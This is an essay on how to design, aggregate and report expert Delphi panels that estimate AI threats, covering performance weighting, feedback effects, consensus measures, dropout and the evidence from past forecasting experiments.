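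Saeri and colleagues used the mean, and report that the experts differed most sharply over the probability of catastrophe. A worried minority may therefore have raised the averages considerably. For dangerous capabilities, 120 panellists claimed expertise. If 24 of them had put the chance of catastrophe at 80% and the other 96 at 6.9%, the mean would be 21.5%, as in the study, but the median would be 6.9%. The researchers have published their data, so anyone can check how closely the real answers resemble this example. In the ransomware exercise by Murray and colleagues, the distribution of total damage was so lopsided that the mean lay above its middle half.

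### Giving some experts more say

All three rules count every expert equally. The alternative is a weighted mean:

$$p = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_n p_n$$

where the weights add up to 1. In the example above, giving the fifth expert a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.15 each would raise the pooled probability from 22% to 34%. The weights can therefore matter as much as the answers, and the facilitator needs a good reason for them.

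Competence weights, which the Kyiv researchers left out to save time, can come from experts' ratings of themselves, their ratings of one another, or an objective record. Self-ratings and colleagues' ratings have both proved poor guides to accuracy. In a small field, researchers who share a school of thought are also likely to rate one another highly, so the largest school would gain influence from its weights as well as its numbers.

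An objective record could mean experience or publications, but a facilitator mainly wants to know how accurate each expert has been in the past, and one well-known method measures this directly.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model in the late 1980s. It is a form of performance weighting, which gives more weight to experts who score better on questions with known answers. Before the real questions, each expert answers test questions from the same field, and only the analysts know the answers. For each test question, the expert usually gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value with a 50% chance, and a high value with a 95% chance. The low and high values form a 90% range.

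The calibration score measures how well these percentages match the results. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the true answers below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value. If $s_k$ is the share that actually falls in each of the four intervals, $p_k$ is the expected share and $n$ is the number of questions, the mismatch is

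$$D = 2n \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least this large by chance. More exactly, it is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds $D$. The table shows the score for ten questions, assuming the true answers fall evenly on both sides of the expert's middle values.

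| True answers outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.55 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 |

An expert could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges and still get a calibration score of 0.55. The information score counters this by rewarding narrow ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores (*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, 2020). Calibration usually affects the weight more, because the calibration score falls so steeply. An expert with four misses and an information score of 2 would get a product of 0.20, about a quarter of the 0.83 for an expert with two misses and an information score of 1. Experts below a cutoff get no weight, according to the review *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019).

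The method suits fields with plenty of recent figures. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used it to predict how much different foods would cost after Britain left the European Union. The study kept individual estimates and weights anonymous, which probably makes it easier for senior people to risk scoring badly.

### Does performance weighting work?

The early evidence for performance weights was weaker than it looked. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison by Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens of 45 studies. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of them, and higher than both equal weights and the single best expert in 27. But Cooke and Goossens scored the methods on the same test questions that set the weights, and with the same measure, the product of calibration and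 information. Their comparison therefore didn't show whether performance weights would do better on new questions.

In 2017, Colson and Cooke cross-validated performance weights by calculating them from some of the test questions in each study and scoring the combined answers on the rest. Performance weights still did better than equal weights in most studies, but by less than when scored on the questions that set the weights. Their advantage came from narrower ranges, and their calibration on the unseen questions was somewhat worse than that of equal weights. A narrower range may suit a company planning its stock, but a government preparing for an AI catastrophe has more to lose from a range that leaves out the true value.

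Critics also doubt that a handful of questions is enough to distinguish good experts from bad. According to the 2020 comparison, Bolger and Rowe argued in 2015 that ten are too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. A simple calculation supports them. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time would still have a 38% chance of missing two or fewer of ten questions, and so of looking well calibrated.

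The problem is worse if the questions are related. The calibration score treats each question as a separate test, but an expert who didn't foresee a sudden advance in AI coding, for example, might miss every question about software. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this kind of dependence. A correction can stop analysts from penalizing an expert repeatedly for one mistake, but five related questions still provide less evidence than five independent ones.

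The best reason to use performance weights is to protect against very poor experts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied them to panels of AI language models, which can answer any number of test questions. When all the models were strong, equal weights did about as well. Performance weights were clearly better when the researchers added unreliable models to the panel, because the test questions identified those models.

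### Finding test questions for AI threats

A good test question comes from the same field as the real one, calls for the same kind of judgement, and has an answer that the experts don't know but the analysts do or soon will. It is hard to meet all these conditions for AI threats. No AI catastrophe has killed a million people, so analysts can't ask about past ones. Figures on lesser harms are often public, so experts who follow the news will remember them, and those who answer at home can look them up.

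The facilitator can ask the experts to predict figures that will come out within a few months, such as the number of complaints mentioning AI in the FBI's next annual report, or the best score on a benchmark by a certain date. Murray and colleagues want to register predictions about controlled experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks, and check them against the results. A panel's experts could also predict these results, and the facilitator could calculate their weights once the experiments were finished.

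These questions mostly test knowledge of current systems and near-term trends. Someone who predicts benchmark scores well may have no special insight into whether governments will react in time to a dangerous model. A list of 24 threats also covers many fields, and an expert's score on questions about fraud is a poor reason to trust their view of biological weapons. Testing experts on each threat separately, with ten questions per threat, would take 240 questions.

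Even when there are no test questions, experts should not be weighted by how their answers compare with the rest of the panel's, because the whole group could be far from the truth. Murray and colleagues, who point out this risk, checked whether their nine experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. An expert with a low correlation may be overconfident, or may know something that the others don't. The correlations would be better used to choose whom to question first in the discussion.

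Equal weights are the safer choice for most panels on AI threats. A few test questions are still worth asking, because they can reveal an expert who misunderstands percentages or gives ranges that are far too narrow. The facilitator can show each expert their own scores before the real questions begin, so that they can widen their ranges if needed.

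## Feedback rounds, agreement and when to stop

Once the panel has rated the merged threats, the facilitator can stop, as the Kyiv researchers did, or show the experts one another's answers and ask again. In a second round, the experts may learn from one another or just copy one another. Either usually brings the answers closer together, so a narrower range doesn't by itself show that the answers have improved.

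### What to send back

The simplest feedback is numerical. Each expert sees the panel's median and the range of the middle half, or a chart of all the answers, next to their own last answer. A former water engineer, for example, might put the chance of an AI-assisted attack on a city's water supply at 40% and then learn that the median is 5%. The median shows that most of the panel disagrees, but gives the engineer no way to check who is right. The engineer may then compromise by moving to perhaps 20%. If nobody else on the panel has worked at a waterworks, that change gives the panel's best information less weight in the result.

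Reasons give people grounds to raise or lower their estimates. The engineer might explain that many plants control their pumps through remote-access software with weak passwords, and others might then raise their estimates. Someone else might reply that criminals have had the same access for years and hardly used it, which would be a good reason for the engineer to lower their estimate.

Comments take longer to read than numbers, so somebody has to condense them. Saeri and colleagues gave panellists the experts' comments, AI-written summaries of those comments and charts of the ratings. One summary, on AI systems pursuing their own goals, began with the experts who predicted substantial to severe harm and only mentioned near the end those who doubted that AI systems have goals at all. That order may have made hurried readers more worried. Panellists could open the original comments beneath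 the summaries, and any study can offer the same safeguard.

### Telling learning from conformity

In this invented example, five experts estimate the chance of a threat and then answer again after one of two kinds of feedback.

| Expert | First answer | After numbers only | After numbers and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 5% | 8% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 4 | 30% | 15% | 35% |
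| 5 | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 30% |

The range narrows in both cases. When the experts saw only numbers, everyone away from the median moved towards it, and the one already there didn't move. People would behave like this if they had learned only where the others stood. When the experts saw reasons, the first two moved well past the old median, which nobody would do just to fit in. They were presumably responding to something the fifth expert wrote.

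They might still have deferred to a persuasive writer, so the facilitator should ask everyone who changes an answer to say why. A panellist who writes "I moved closer to the group" is admitting to conformity. One panellist in the study by Saeri and colleagues assigned governments and regulators more responsibility for AI that works less well for some groups because only they can set and enforce binding standards, which is a much better reason. Others continued to disagree with the majority, including one who complained that colleagues overlooked how often users goad AI systems into producing toxic content. The researchers chose these comments partly for their clarity, so the comments show only that some panellists argued with the feedback.

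It also helps to know who changed their answers between rounds. The panel may be learning if specialists in a threat keep their answers and others move closer to them, but something has probably gone wrong if the specialists give way to a majority from other fields. The facilitator can check this only by linking each person's answers across rounds, which can be done with anonymous code numbers.

### Experiments on seeing other people's answers

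People also change their minds just from being asked twice, so an experiment on feedback needs a comparison without feedback. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues included one in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They had 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, estimate facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Each student answered every question five times, alone in a cubicle. Between estimates, the students saw either no feedback, the group's mean or everyone's individual answers, depending on the question. They earned money for accuracy but not for agreeing.

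When students could see other people's estimates, their answers became more similar, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The correct answer ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident.

A small example shows how this can happen. The true value is 9, and three people first guess 2, 6 and 10, then 5, 6 and 7. The mean is 6 both times. The first range includes the truth and the second does not, so someone who relied on the second range would be more misled. Yet the individuals have improved, as this identity shows:

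$$(\bar{x} - t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - t)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

Here $t$ is the truth, $x_i$ is each of the $n$ guesses and $\bar{x}$ is their mean. The group's squared error equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus the spread of the guesses. In the example, $9 = 19.67 - 10.67$ before and $9 = 9.67 - 0.67$ after. The individual guesses got closer to the truth on average, but the group's error stayed the same.

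In the experiment the group's error did fall slightly, mostly among students who saw the mean, but Lorenz and colleagues attribute this largely to luck. A few people guessed enormous numbers, which inflated the mean. Across all the groups, the first estimates of the number of murders averaged 838, while the median was 170 and the truth was 198. Seeing the mean pulled the low guesses up, which happened to move them towards the truth. A panel on AI threats could drift upwards in the same way if a few members give very high probabilities and the facilitator returns only the mean. Returning the median or a chart of all the answers would be safer.

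Later studies give a more favourable picture of social influence. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found that estimates improved by about the same amount whether people saw everyone's answers or only an average. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four sets of experimental data covering 2,885 people. They found that whether influence helped depended on how the first estimates were distributed, combined with how far a few people dominated the exchange. A facilitator should therefore look at the spread of the first answers before deciding what feedback to give the experts.

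Most of the gain from feedback may come from the first exchange. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (2016) describes an experiment in which people in groups of six guessed proportions over three rounds. The median individual error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange and only to 9.8 after the second.

*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015) warns that people tend to move towards the most common answers, so a group can agree on a value far from the truth. It proposes using each person's resistance to influence to improve the group's estimate. This may work when the people who know the answer are the ones who refuse to change theirs. On a threat panel, however, someone might refuse because they are stubborn or have a stake in the result.

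All these experiments used questions with checkable answers, and Lorenz's students exchanged numerical answers without giving reasons. The experiments are therefore good evidence against purely numerical feedback but weaker evidence against feedback in general.

### Kendall's W

Kendall's W, the usual measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 if every expert gives the same order, and 0 if all the threats end up with the same total of ranks. Three experts rank four threats like this:

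| | Threat A | Threat B | Threat C | Threat D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Expert 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Rank sum | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

The average rank sum is 7.5. The first step is to add up the squared distances from that average:

$$S = (4-7.5)^2 + (6-7.5)^2 + (8-7.5)^2 + (12-7.5)^2 = 35$$

With $m$ experts and $n$ threats, the largest possible value of $S$ is $m^2(n^3-n)/12$, which is 45 here. W is the actual value divided by the largest possible one:

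$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)} = \frac{12 \times 35}{9 \times 60} \approx 0.78$$

Schmidt (1997) set out a statistical procedure for ranking-type Delphis because earlier studies often lacked a definite method and statistical support for their conclusions. He interprets W as follows.

| W | Agreement | Confidence in the ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Very weak | None |
| 0.3 | Weak | Low |
| 0.5 | Moderate | Fair |
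| 0.7 | Strong | High |
| 0.9 | Unusually strong | Very high |

By his rules, the facilitator stops when W reaches about 0.7 or levels off from one round to the next. The second rule matters because some panels will never reach 0.7, and more rounds would only tire them out.

On this scale the three experts agree strongly, but much of their agreement is about threat D, which they all put last. Without D, the rank sums are still 4, 6 and 8, but W drops to 0.44. A facilitator could therefore raise W by adding a threat that everyone considers trivial. When the top of the list matters most, recalculating W for the leading threats alone is worthwhile.

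Small panels also produce high values of W by chance. If experts ranked at random, W would average $1/m$, which is 0.33 for three experts and 0.11 for nine. Three experts ranking four threats at random would get a W of 0.78 or more about one time in 18.

A low W can be just as misleading. If five of nine experts rank four threats A, B, C, D and the other four rank them in reverse, W is only 0.01, even though the experts within each camp agree perfectly. The report should describe both camps instead of printing an average order.

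### Percentage thresholds

For ratings, researchers more often look at the percentage of answers that lie close together, but there is no standard percentage that counts as agreement. For example, if 20 experts rate a threat from 1 to 5, and one gives it a 2, four give it a 3, eleven give it a 4 and four give it a 5, the median is 4.

| Rule | Result | Agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% choose one of the two highest ratings | 75% | Yes |
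| At least 80% choose the same two neighbouring ratings | 75% | No |
| At least 90% are within one point of the median | 95% | Yes |
| At least 90% are within one point, and over 50% are on the median | 95% and 55% | Yes |
| At least 90% are within one point, and over 60% are on the median | 95% and 55% | No |

A facilitator who chooses the rule for agreement after seeing the answers can choose one that gives whichever result they want. Publishing the rule before the first round and reporting the full spread of answers alongside the result addresses this problem. Small panels also need to check how many people a percentage represents. On a panel of nine, a 90% rule requires all nine to agree, since eight is 89%.

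The last three rules in the table all appear in the study by Saeri and colleagues. For ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, the methods section defines agreement as 90% of answers within one point of the median and over 60% on it. A supplement gives the second figure as over 50%, and the notes to several charts mention only the 90%. This may be just an editing slip, but it matters because an even split across three neighbouring ratings would count as agreement under the 90% rule alone, which the researchers say they wanted to avoid.

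It could also affect their finding that experts agreed most at the extremes: 81% of cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable" met the threshold, against 14% of those with "moderately vulnerable". The requirement for over 50% of answers to be on the median is nearly automatic when the median is 5 on a five-point scale, because about half the answers or more must then be fives, but not when the median is 3. The stricter rules therefore favour the extremes, whereas the 90% rule alone makes agreement harder there, because only two ratings lie within a point of 5. Recounting the published data under each rule would show how much of the pattern remains.

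### Agreement and stability

Agreement is how close the experts' answers are within a round, and stability is how little those answers change between rounds. If half the experts answer 10% and half answer 60% in two consecutive rounds, their answers are stable even though they disagree, and a third round would probably waste everyone's time. A panel that settles on 5% in one round and 20% in the next has agreed both times, but its answer is not stable, and the facilitator should find out what changed before stopping.

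Khodyakov and colleagues name three usual reasons to stop: the answers are stable, the panel agrees, or a planned number of rounds is over. For threats, stability is the best of these because it puts no pressure on a minority to give way. It works well with a fixed maximum, such as three rounds, so that the experts know the most they will be asked to do.

The facilitator should measure stability person by person, because a median can stay the same even if ten experts' answers rise and ten fall. Saeri and colleagues filled in each expert's earlier answers in the later questionnaires. This saved work, but an expert who clicked straight through would look as stable as one who had reconsidered. Leaving the boxes blank for a random half of the panel would show how much of the stability came from the prefilled answers.

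### Two AI panels that did not agree

Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, wanted experts to agree on priorities, but the experts didn't. The study ran three rounds between October 2019 and October 2020. In the first round, experts named the most important ethical and human rights issues and ways to deal with them. In the second they rated the issues and 52 countermeasures, and in the third they chose up to three of the 15 highest-scoring measures.

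The most popular choice, methods for systematically testing AI systems, got 16 votes from 43 people. Even its supporters named different bodies to carry it out, from "industries" to "global experts". The top-ranked issue also depended on the question asked. Misuse of data came first for the number of people affected, bias and discrimination for importance, and job losses for the likelihood of public debate.

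Stahl and colleagues offer two explanations for the scattered votes: "AI" covers too many technologies to have one set of problems, and the problems are so entangled that nobody can rank them separately. Both are plausible, and both are reasons to ask about something narrower, such as AI in medicine. But the study's design may also explain some of the scatter. The panel never answered the same question twice, so its members could not revise their ratings after seeing the others'. The experts had different priorities when they voted, but they might have changed them after hearing one another's arguments.

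The scoring may also have shaped the list. No legislation reached the top 15, although the European Union adopted its AI Act four years later. The researchers averaged scores for how desirable, feasible and probable each measure was, which favors measures that already exist, such as ethical codes. A law that experts wanted but thought unlikely could therefore miss the top 15. Many of the scores were also too close to tell apart statistically, so the cut after the fifteenth measure was partly arbitrary.

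The second panel was designed to find disagreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes this policy Delphi of 29 European experts, held in two rounds in 2024. Its most useful result is one that a single "priority" score would have hidden. About 86% of the experts thought it desirable to have strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely.

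Several experts stressed citizen participation in their written comments, yet it came last when the panel ranked priorities. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that the experts wanted it but doubted it was feasible. On whether governments can keep up with AI, one expert called for faster decision-making, while another objected that laws exist to set the values that technology must follow. More data would not settle that dispute. Saeri and colleagues make a similar distinction in their results. They say evidence could in principle settle who is exposed to a threat, but who should be responsible for it is largely a question of values. A threat report should state whether the disagreements it describes are about evidence or values.

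Ojanen and colleagues also labelled each answer by level of agreement, but their labels overstate it. They called consensus "high" when two neighbouring ratings together drew at least 80% of the answers. On whether governments would soon severely restrict larger AI models for safety reasons, 41% said this was unlikely and 41% were neutral, which counted as high consensus even though the neutral group had not taken a view.

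With so few people, one person's answer can change whether a statement reaches the lower cut-off of 60%. Eleven of 19 experts (58%) agreed that the EU should regulate the chips and computing power behind AI, which counted as no consensus, but one more would have made it 63%. The panel was designed to bring out disagreement, but only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second, so it had little chance of hearing the companies' side.

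### Dropout

Agreement can rise without anyone changing their mind if dissenting experts leave the panel. If six of ten experts rate a threat as serious, agreement is 60%. If two of the other four then leave, agreement rises to six of eight, or 75%, which meets a common threshold. Experts in the minority may be the most likely to leave, since they see in each new summary that most of the panel disagrees with them.

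To check whether agreement rose because people dropped out, the facilitator can recalculate first-round agreement using only the people who finished. If most of the increase disappears, it came from the departures. Comparing the first-round answers of people who left and people who stayed also shows whether one side lost more members.

This is impossible if nobody can link each person's answers across rounds. The ethics panel had 41, 26 and 43 usable responses in its three rounds, so at least 17 people in the last round had given no usable answer in the second. Stahl and colleagues couldn't follow individuals because their ethics approval allowed only anonymous data. In the European study, only 12 of the 29 experts answered both rounds, so changes of mind could be recorded only for those 12. Ojanen and colleagues let newcomers in to widen the range of views, which suits a policy Delphi but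 would invalidate a measurement of convergence.

Long questionnaires drive people away. The 52 measures in the ethics study required 156 ratings, not counting those for the issues, and Stahl and colleagues think this effort reduced the number of responses. It would help to ask each expert about fewer threats and to invite everyone from the first round back for the third, even if they missed the second.

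### What the report must contain

The manual by Khodyakov and colleagues covers reporting as well as design, and includes a tool for judging published studies. Among other things, it covers the flow of panellists through the rounds, the limits of the process and the return of results to the panel. DELPHISTAR, an international guideline, is more detailed. Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues (2024), in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, developed it through a Delphi study in which people who had published Delphi studies judged 65 proposed items. They kept items that at least 75% of the panel rated six or seven out of seven. The final list has 38 items, 20 of them about method.

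Their panel shrank from 91 people to 69 and then 56, so the dropout check should be applied to the guideline too. The guideline still addresses real gaps. Niederberger and colleagues cite reviews that found published studies often omit the form of feedback, the reason for the number of rounds, when the researchers defined consensus, and the response rate in each round. Some studies also use the term Delphi for a single survey.

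For a panel on AI threats, the report should contain at least:

- the exact questions in every round, and any changes to the wording
- how the facilitator found the experts, and how many were invited, answered and left in each round
- a sample of the feedback, including any summary written by an AI model
- the rule for agreement and the rule for stopping, with the date on which the researchers fixed them
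- the spread of answers for each threat in every round, with the number of people who judged it
- how many experts changed their answers, in which direction and for what reasons
- the threats that divided the panel, with the best argument from each side
- the individual answers, without names but with a code that links the rounds

The last item lets readers redo most of the others. But in a small field, a code combined with a job title and a country may identify someone, so the researchers should remove or group such details before publication. They should also tell the experts beforehand what they will release.

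## Is the group more reliable than its members?

The Kyiv researchers claimed that pooling their experts' knowledge made it "more reliable", but a list of threats can be reliable in several ways. A list has good coverage if it leaves out few of the threats that exist. It is repeatable if another panel, chosen and questioned in the same way, would produce much the same list and scores. Its probabilities are accurate if they match how often the harms occur.

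A study can do well on coverage, repeatability or accuracy and badly on another of the three. Nine pooled lists cover at least as much as any one of them. Two panels of people with the same training may make exactly the same mistakes, so a repeatable result can still be wrong. Estimating how many threats are missing gives some evidence on coverage, and repeating the panel gives some on repeatability. Accuracy matters most to a government deciding how much to spend, but it is the hardest to check because most of the threats haven't happened. Researchers have tested it mainly on questions with known answers.

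### What averaging can cancel

Averaging works because people err in different directions. If the true value is 10 and three experts estimate 4, 11 and 21, their mean is 12, which is off by 2. The experts are off by 6, 1 and 11, or 6 on average. The mean is more accurate than the average expert but less accurate than the best one. Anyone who knew beforehand which expert was best should use that estimate alone, but usually nobody knows.

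As with the Zurich students, the group's squared error is the members' average squared error minus the spread of their estimates:

$$(12-10)^2 = \frac{36+1+121}{3} - \frac{64+1+81}{3} \approx 52.7 - 48.7 = 4$$

Since the spread can't be negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error. This holds for any panel, even one that knows nothing about the subject, so it is a weak guarantee of accuracy. If the experts had said 14, 15 and 16, their mean would be off by 5, and so would the average expert. All three would err on the same side, so averaging would cancel almost none of their error.

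Experts on AI threats probably share many errors, because they read the same papers and talk to the same people. Let $\sigma$ be the typical size of one expert's error (its standard deviation) and $\rho$ the correlation between any two experts' errors. The variance of the mean of $n$ experts is then

$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

Adding experts shrinks only the second term. The table shows the resulting standard error, the square root of the variance. Its last column gives the correlation between the errors of two panels of a given size drawn from the same pool of experts.

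| Experts | Standard error if errors are independent | Standard error if $\rho = 0.3$ | Correlation between two panels' errors if $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.33σ | 0.61σ | 0.79 |
| 30 | 0.18σ | 0.57σ | 0.93 |
| 272 | 0.06σ | 0.55σ | 0.99 |

With a correlation of 0.3, going from the nine experts in Kyiv to the 272 in the study by Saeri and colleagues would reduce the standard error by only about a tenth. The 0.3 is illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation for AI threats. But if a more varied panel lowered it to 0.1, nine experts would have a standard error of 0.45σ, which is smaller than that of the 272 at 0.3. A facilitator with money for more experts should therefore spend it on people from other fields.

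The last column shows that two panels of 272 would give nearly identical answers, mostly because both would reproduce the same error. Readers could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation.

Votes follow a similar rule, which the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that voters judge independently and that each has the same chance $p$ of being right. If $p$ is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If $p$ is below one half, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows.

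| Chance that each voter is right | One voter | Majority of 9 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 73% | 98% |
| 40% | 40% | 27% | 2% |

The theorem supports majority votes only on questions that most voters get right, though it is sometimes used to defend them in general. Most of a panel may well be wrong about whether to keep an unfamiliar threat. If most members wrongly believe that a certain kind of attack is impossible, recruiting more people like them makes the panel more likely to drop that threat from the list.

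### Telephones in Africa

Dalkey ran experiments at RAND in 1968 to test whether Delphi's extra rounds improve on a simple average. He paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate facts such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but could reason towards them. Their first estimates for the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000.

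Simple pooling helped a great deal. Dalkey drew groups of different sizes at random from the first answers and found that the average error of their medians kept falling as the groups grew to 29, the largest size. He also drew pairs of groups, compared their medians on 20 questions, and found that the medians of larger groups agreed more closely. This is good evidence that the results are repeatable, though only among students from the same few classrooms.

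The second round helped less. The students saw their group's median and the range of the middle half of its answers, then answered again. The median became more accurate on 89 questions, stayed the same on 80 and became less accurate on 51, so 64% of the changes were improvements. In all 11 groups, the median improved at least as often as it got worse, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. But Dalkey called the size of the improvement "not particularly impressive", and when a group's first answer was already very accurate, feedback tended to make it worse.

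The group's average improved partly because the students who kept their first answers had been more accurate than those who changed them. When the others moved towards the median, they also moved towards these more accurate answers. Dalkey found a weaker pull towards the truth as well, which he couldn't explain.

The answers also converged faster than they improved. In the first round, questions with a wide spread of answers had larger errors on average, so a narrow spread was a fair sign of accuracy. After feedback, questions with the same spread had larger errors than in the first round. Dalkey concluded that the students had converged too much. A threat study that reports only the final range will therefore make its panel look more accurate than it is.

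Dalkey also compared questionnaires with discussion. Two groups of five graduate students answered 20 questions. Each group used the questionnaire for half the questions and discussion for the other half. The questionnaire was more accurate on 13 questions and discussion on seven. If the methods were equally good, chance would give the questionnaire at least 13 wins about 13% of the time. In a second experiment, with 23 people, feedback improved the group's median on eight questions and worsened it on four. Discussion in small groups, mostly of three, then improved nine medians and worsened eight.

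A separate experiment by Campbell gave a clearer result. Graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators, some using Delphi and others using whatever methods they liked. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate for 13 indicators and the other forecasts for two. But the comparison groups had no set procedure, so the experiment mainly shows that some structure is better than none.

### Sackman's attack on Delphi

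In 1975 Harold Sackman expanded his RAND critique into a book, *Delphi Critique*. He objected that Delphi researchers ignored the standards psychologists apply to questionnaires, chose their experts loosely, and accepted quick answers to vague questions. Because the experts were anonymous, nobody had to answer for a careless estimate. He also thought that feedback produced agreement through group suggestion, so the final consensus was partly the researchers' own creation.

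Peter Goldschmidt replied that Sackman had blamed the method for the faults of badly run studies. Joseph Coates defended Delphi as a last resort for problems that no adequate model covers, and thought Sackman had missed the point by holding it to the standards of scientific measurement.

Both replies have some merit, but neither addresses the complaint about consensus, which Dalkey's data on convergence support. Goldschmidt's argument also means that no result can count against the method, because every failure counts as a badly run study. Coates's defence suits a policy Delphi, which collects arguments, but not a threat study that publishes a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, because that percentage is a claim about the world and can be wrong.

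Sackman's complaint about loose procedures still affects how to interpret the evidence. Rowe and Wright acknowledge that researchers have tested such different versions of Delphi that, on a harsh reading, the experiments reveal little about the method. They prefer to treat the versions as variants of one loosely specified technique, which at least lets them look for the features that affect the results.

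### Twelve wins and two losses

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, counted how often Delphi had outperformed the alternatives in accuracy or quality of judgement. The table combines their count with their later summary of studies on the nominal group technique.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | No clear difference | Delphi worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging separate answers | 12 | 2 | 2 |
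| Ordinary group discussion | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Nominal group technique | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Of the 12 studies in which Delphi did better than simple averaging, only five found a significant improvement overall, and two of those five may have analysed the same data. Another five leaned towards Delphi without a clear result, and the other two found an advantage only under certain conditions. One of those two found that Delphi improved estimates of when an event would happen but not of whether it would happen, which is discouraging because threat studies mostly concern whether an event will happen.

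Counting studies also gives an experiment with four questions the same weight as one with hundreds. Still, if Delphi made no difference, losses would be about as common as wins, but they are much rarer. This suggests that Delphi usually improves modestly on a simple average.

The last row of the table suggests that the improvement doesn't depend on the format. In both Delphi and the nominal group technique, people answer privately, learn something from the others, and answer privately again. A facilitator can choose between them on cost and convenience.

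The information people get from the others may matter more. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some participants only averages, others only reasons, and a third group nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but their changes tended to be in the right direction, and their accuracy improved the most. Dalkey had found no benefit from reasons in his experiments, but his students were guessing at almanac facts and may have had few good reasons to share.

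Most of the experiments used students, and many used almanac questions. Brockhoff's *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-face Discussion* tested whether success on such questions carries over to forecasting. People who worked in banking answered both factual and forecasting questions over five rounds, in Delphi groups of different sizes. The table shows the typical error in the third round, as a percentage of the correct answer.

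| Group size | Factual questions | Forecasting questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 28% |
| 7 | 7% | 43% |
| 9 | 9% | 16% |
| 11 | 23% | 10% |

The group of seven was the best on facts and the worst on forecasts, and the reverse was true of the group of 11. There was only one group of each size, with about ten questions of each type, so chance may have produced the pattern. Still, the results don't support the assumption that a group good at facts will also be good at forecasts. Brockhoff also ran discussion groups. According to Rowe and Wright, his Delphi groups did better than the discussion groups on factual questions and worse on forecasts, although the forecasts may have been harder.

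Hemming and colleagues came closer to real forecasting when they tested the IDEA protocol. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups, asked about conditions on the Great Barrier Reef that nobody could yet look up, and scored the answers when the results came in. The groups' pooled estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and discussion between the two rounds improved the estimates further. However, many of the quantities, such as wind speed, vary within a range that past records show, and nobody has such records for an AI system escaping human control.

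### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was the largest attempt to combine knowledge of AI with skill at forecasting. Some of its 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on shorter-term questions. Participants discussed the tournament's questions in teams and could win prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

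As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains, the plan was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to lead both groups to the same good predictions. That didn't happen. These were the median estimates for AI when the institute published its results in 2023:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
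| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. This is a problem for any method that relies on feedback to produce agreement, because the participants had time, money at stake and full access to one another's reasons, which is more than most Delphi panels get. If the two groups had been combined into one panel, the median would have hidden their disagreement and depended mainly on how many of each the institute had invited.

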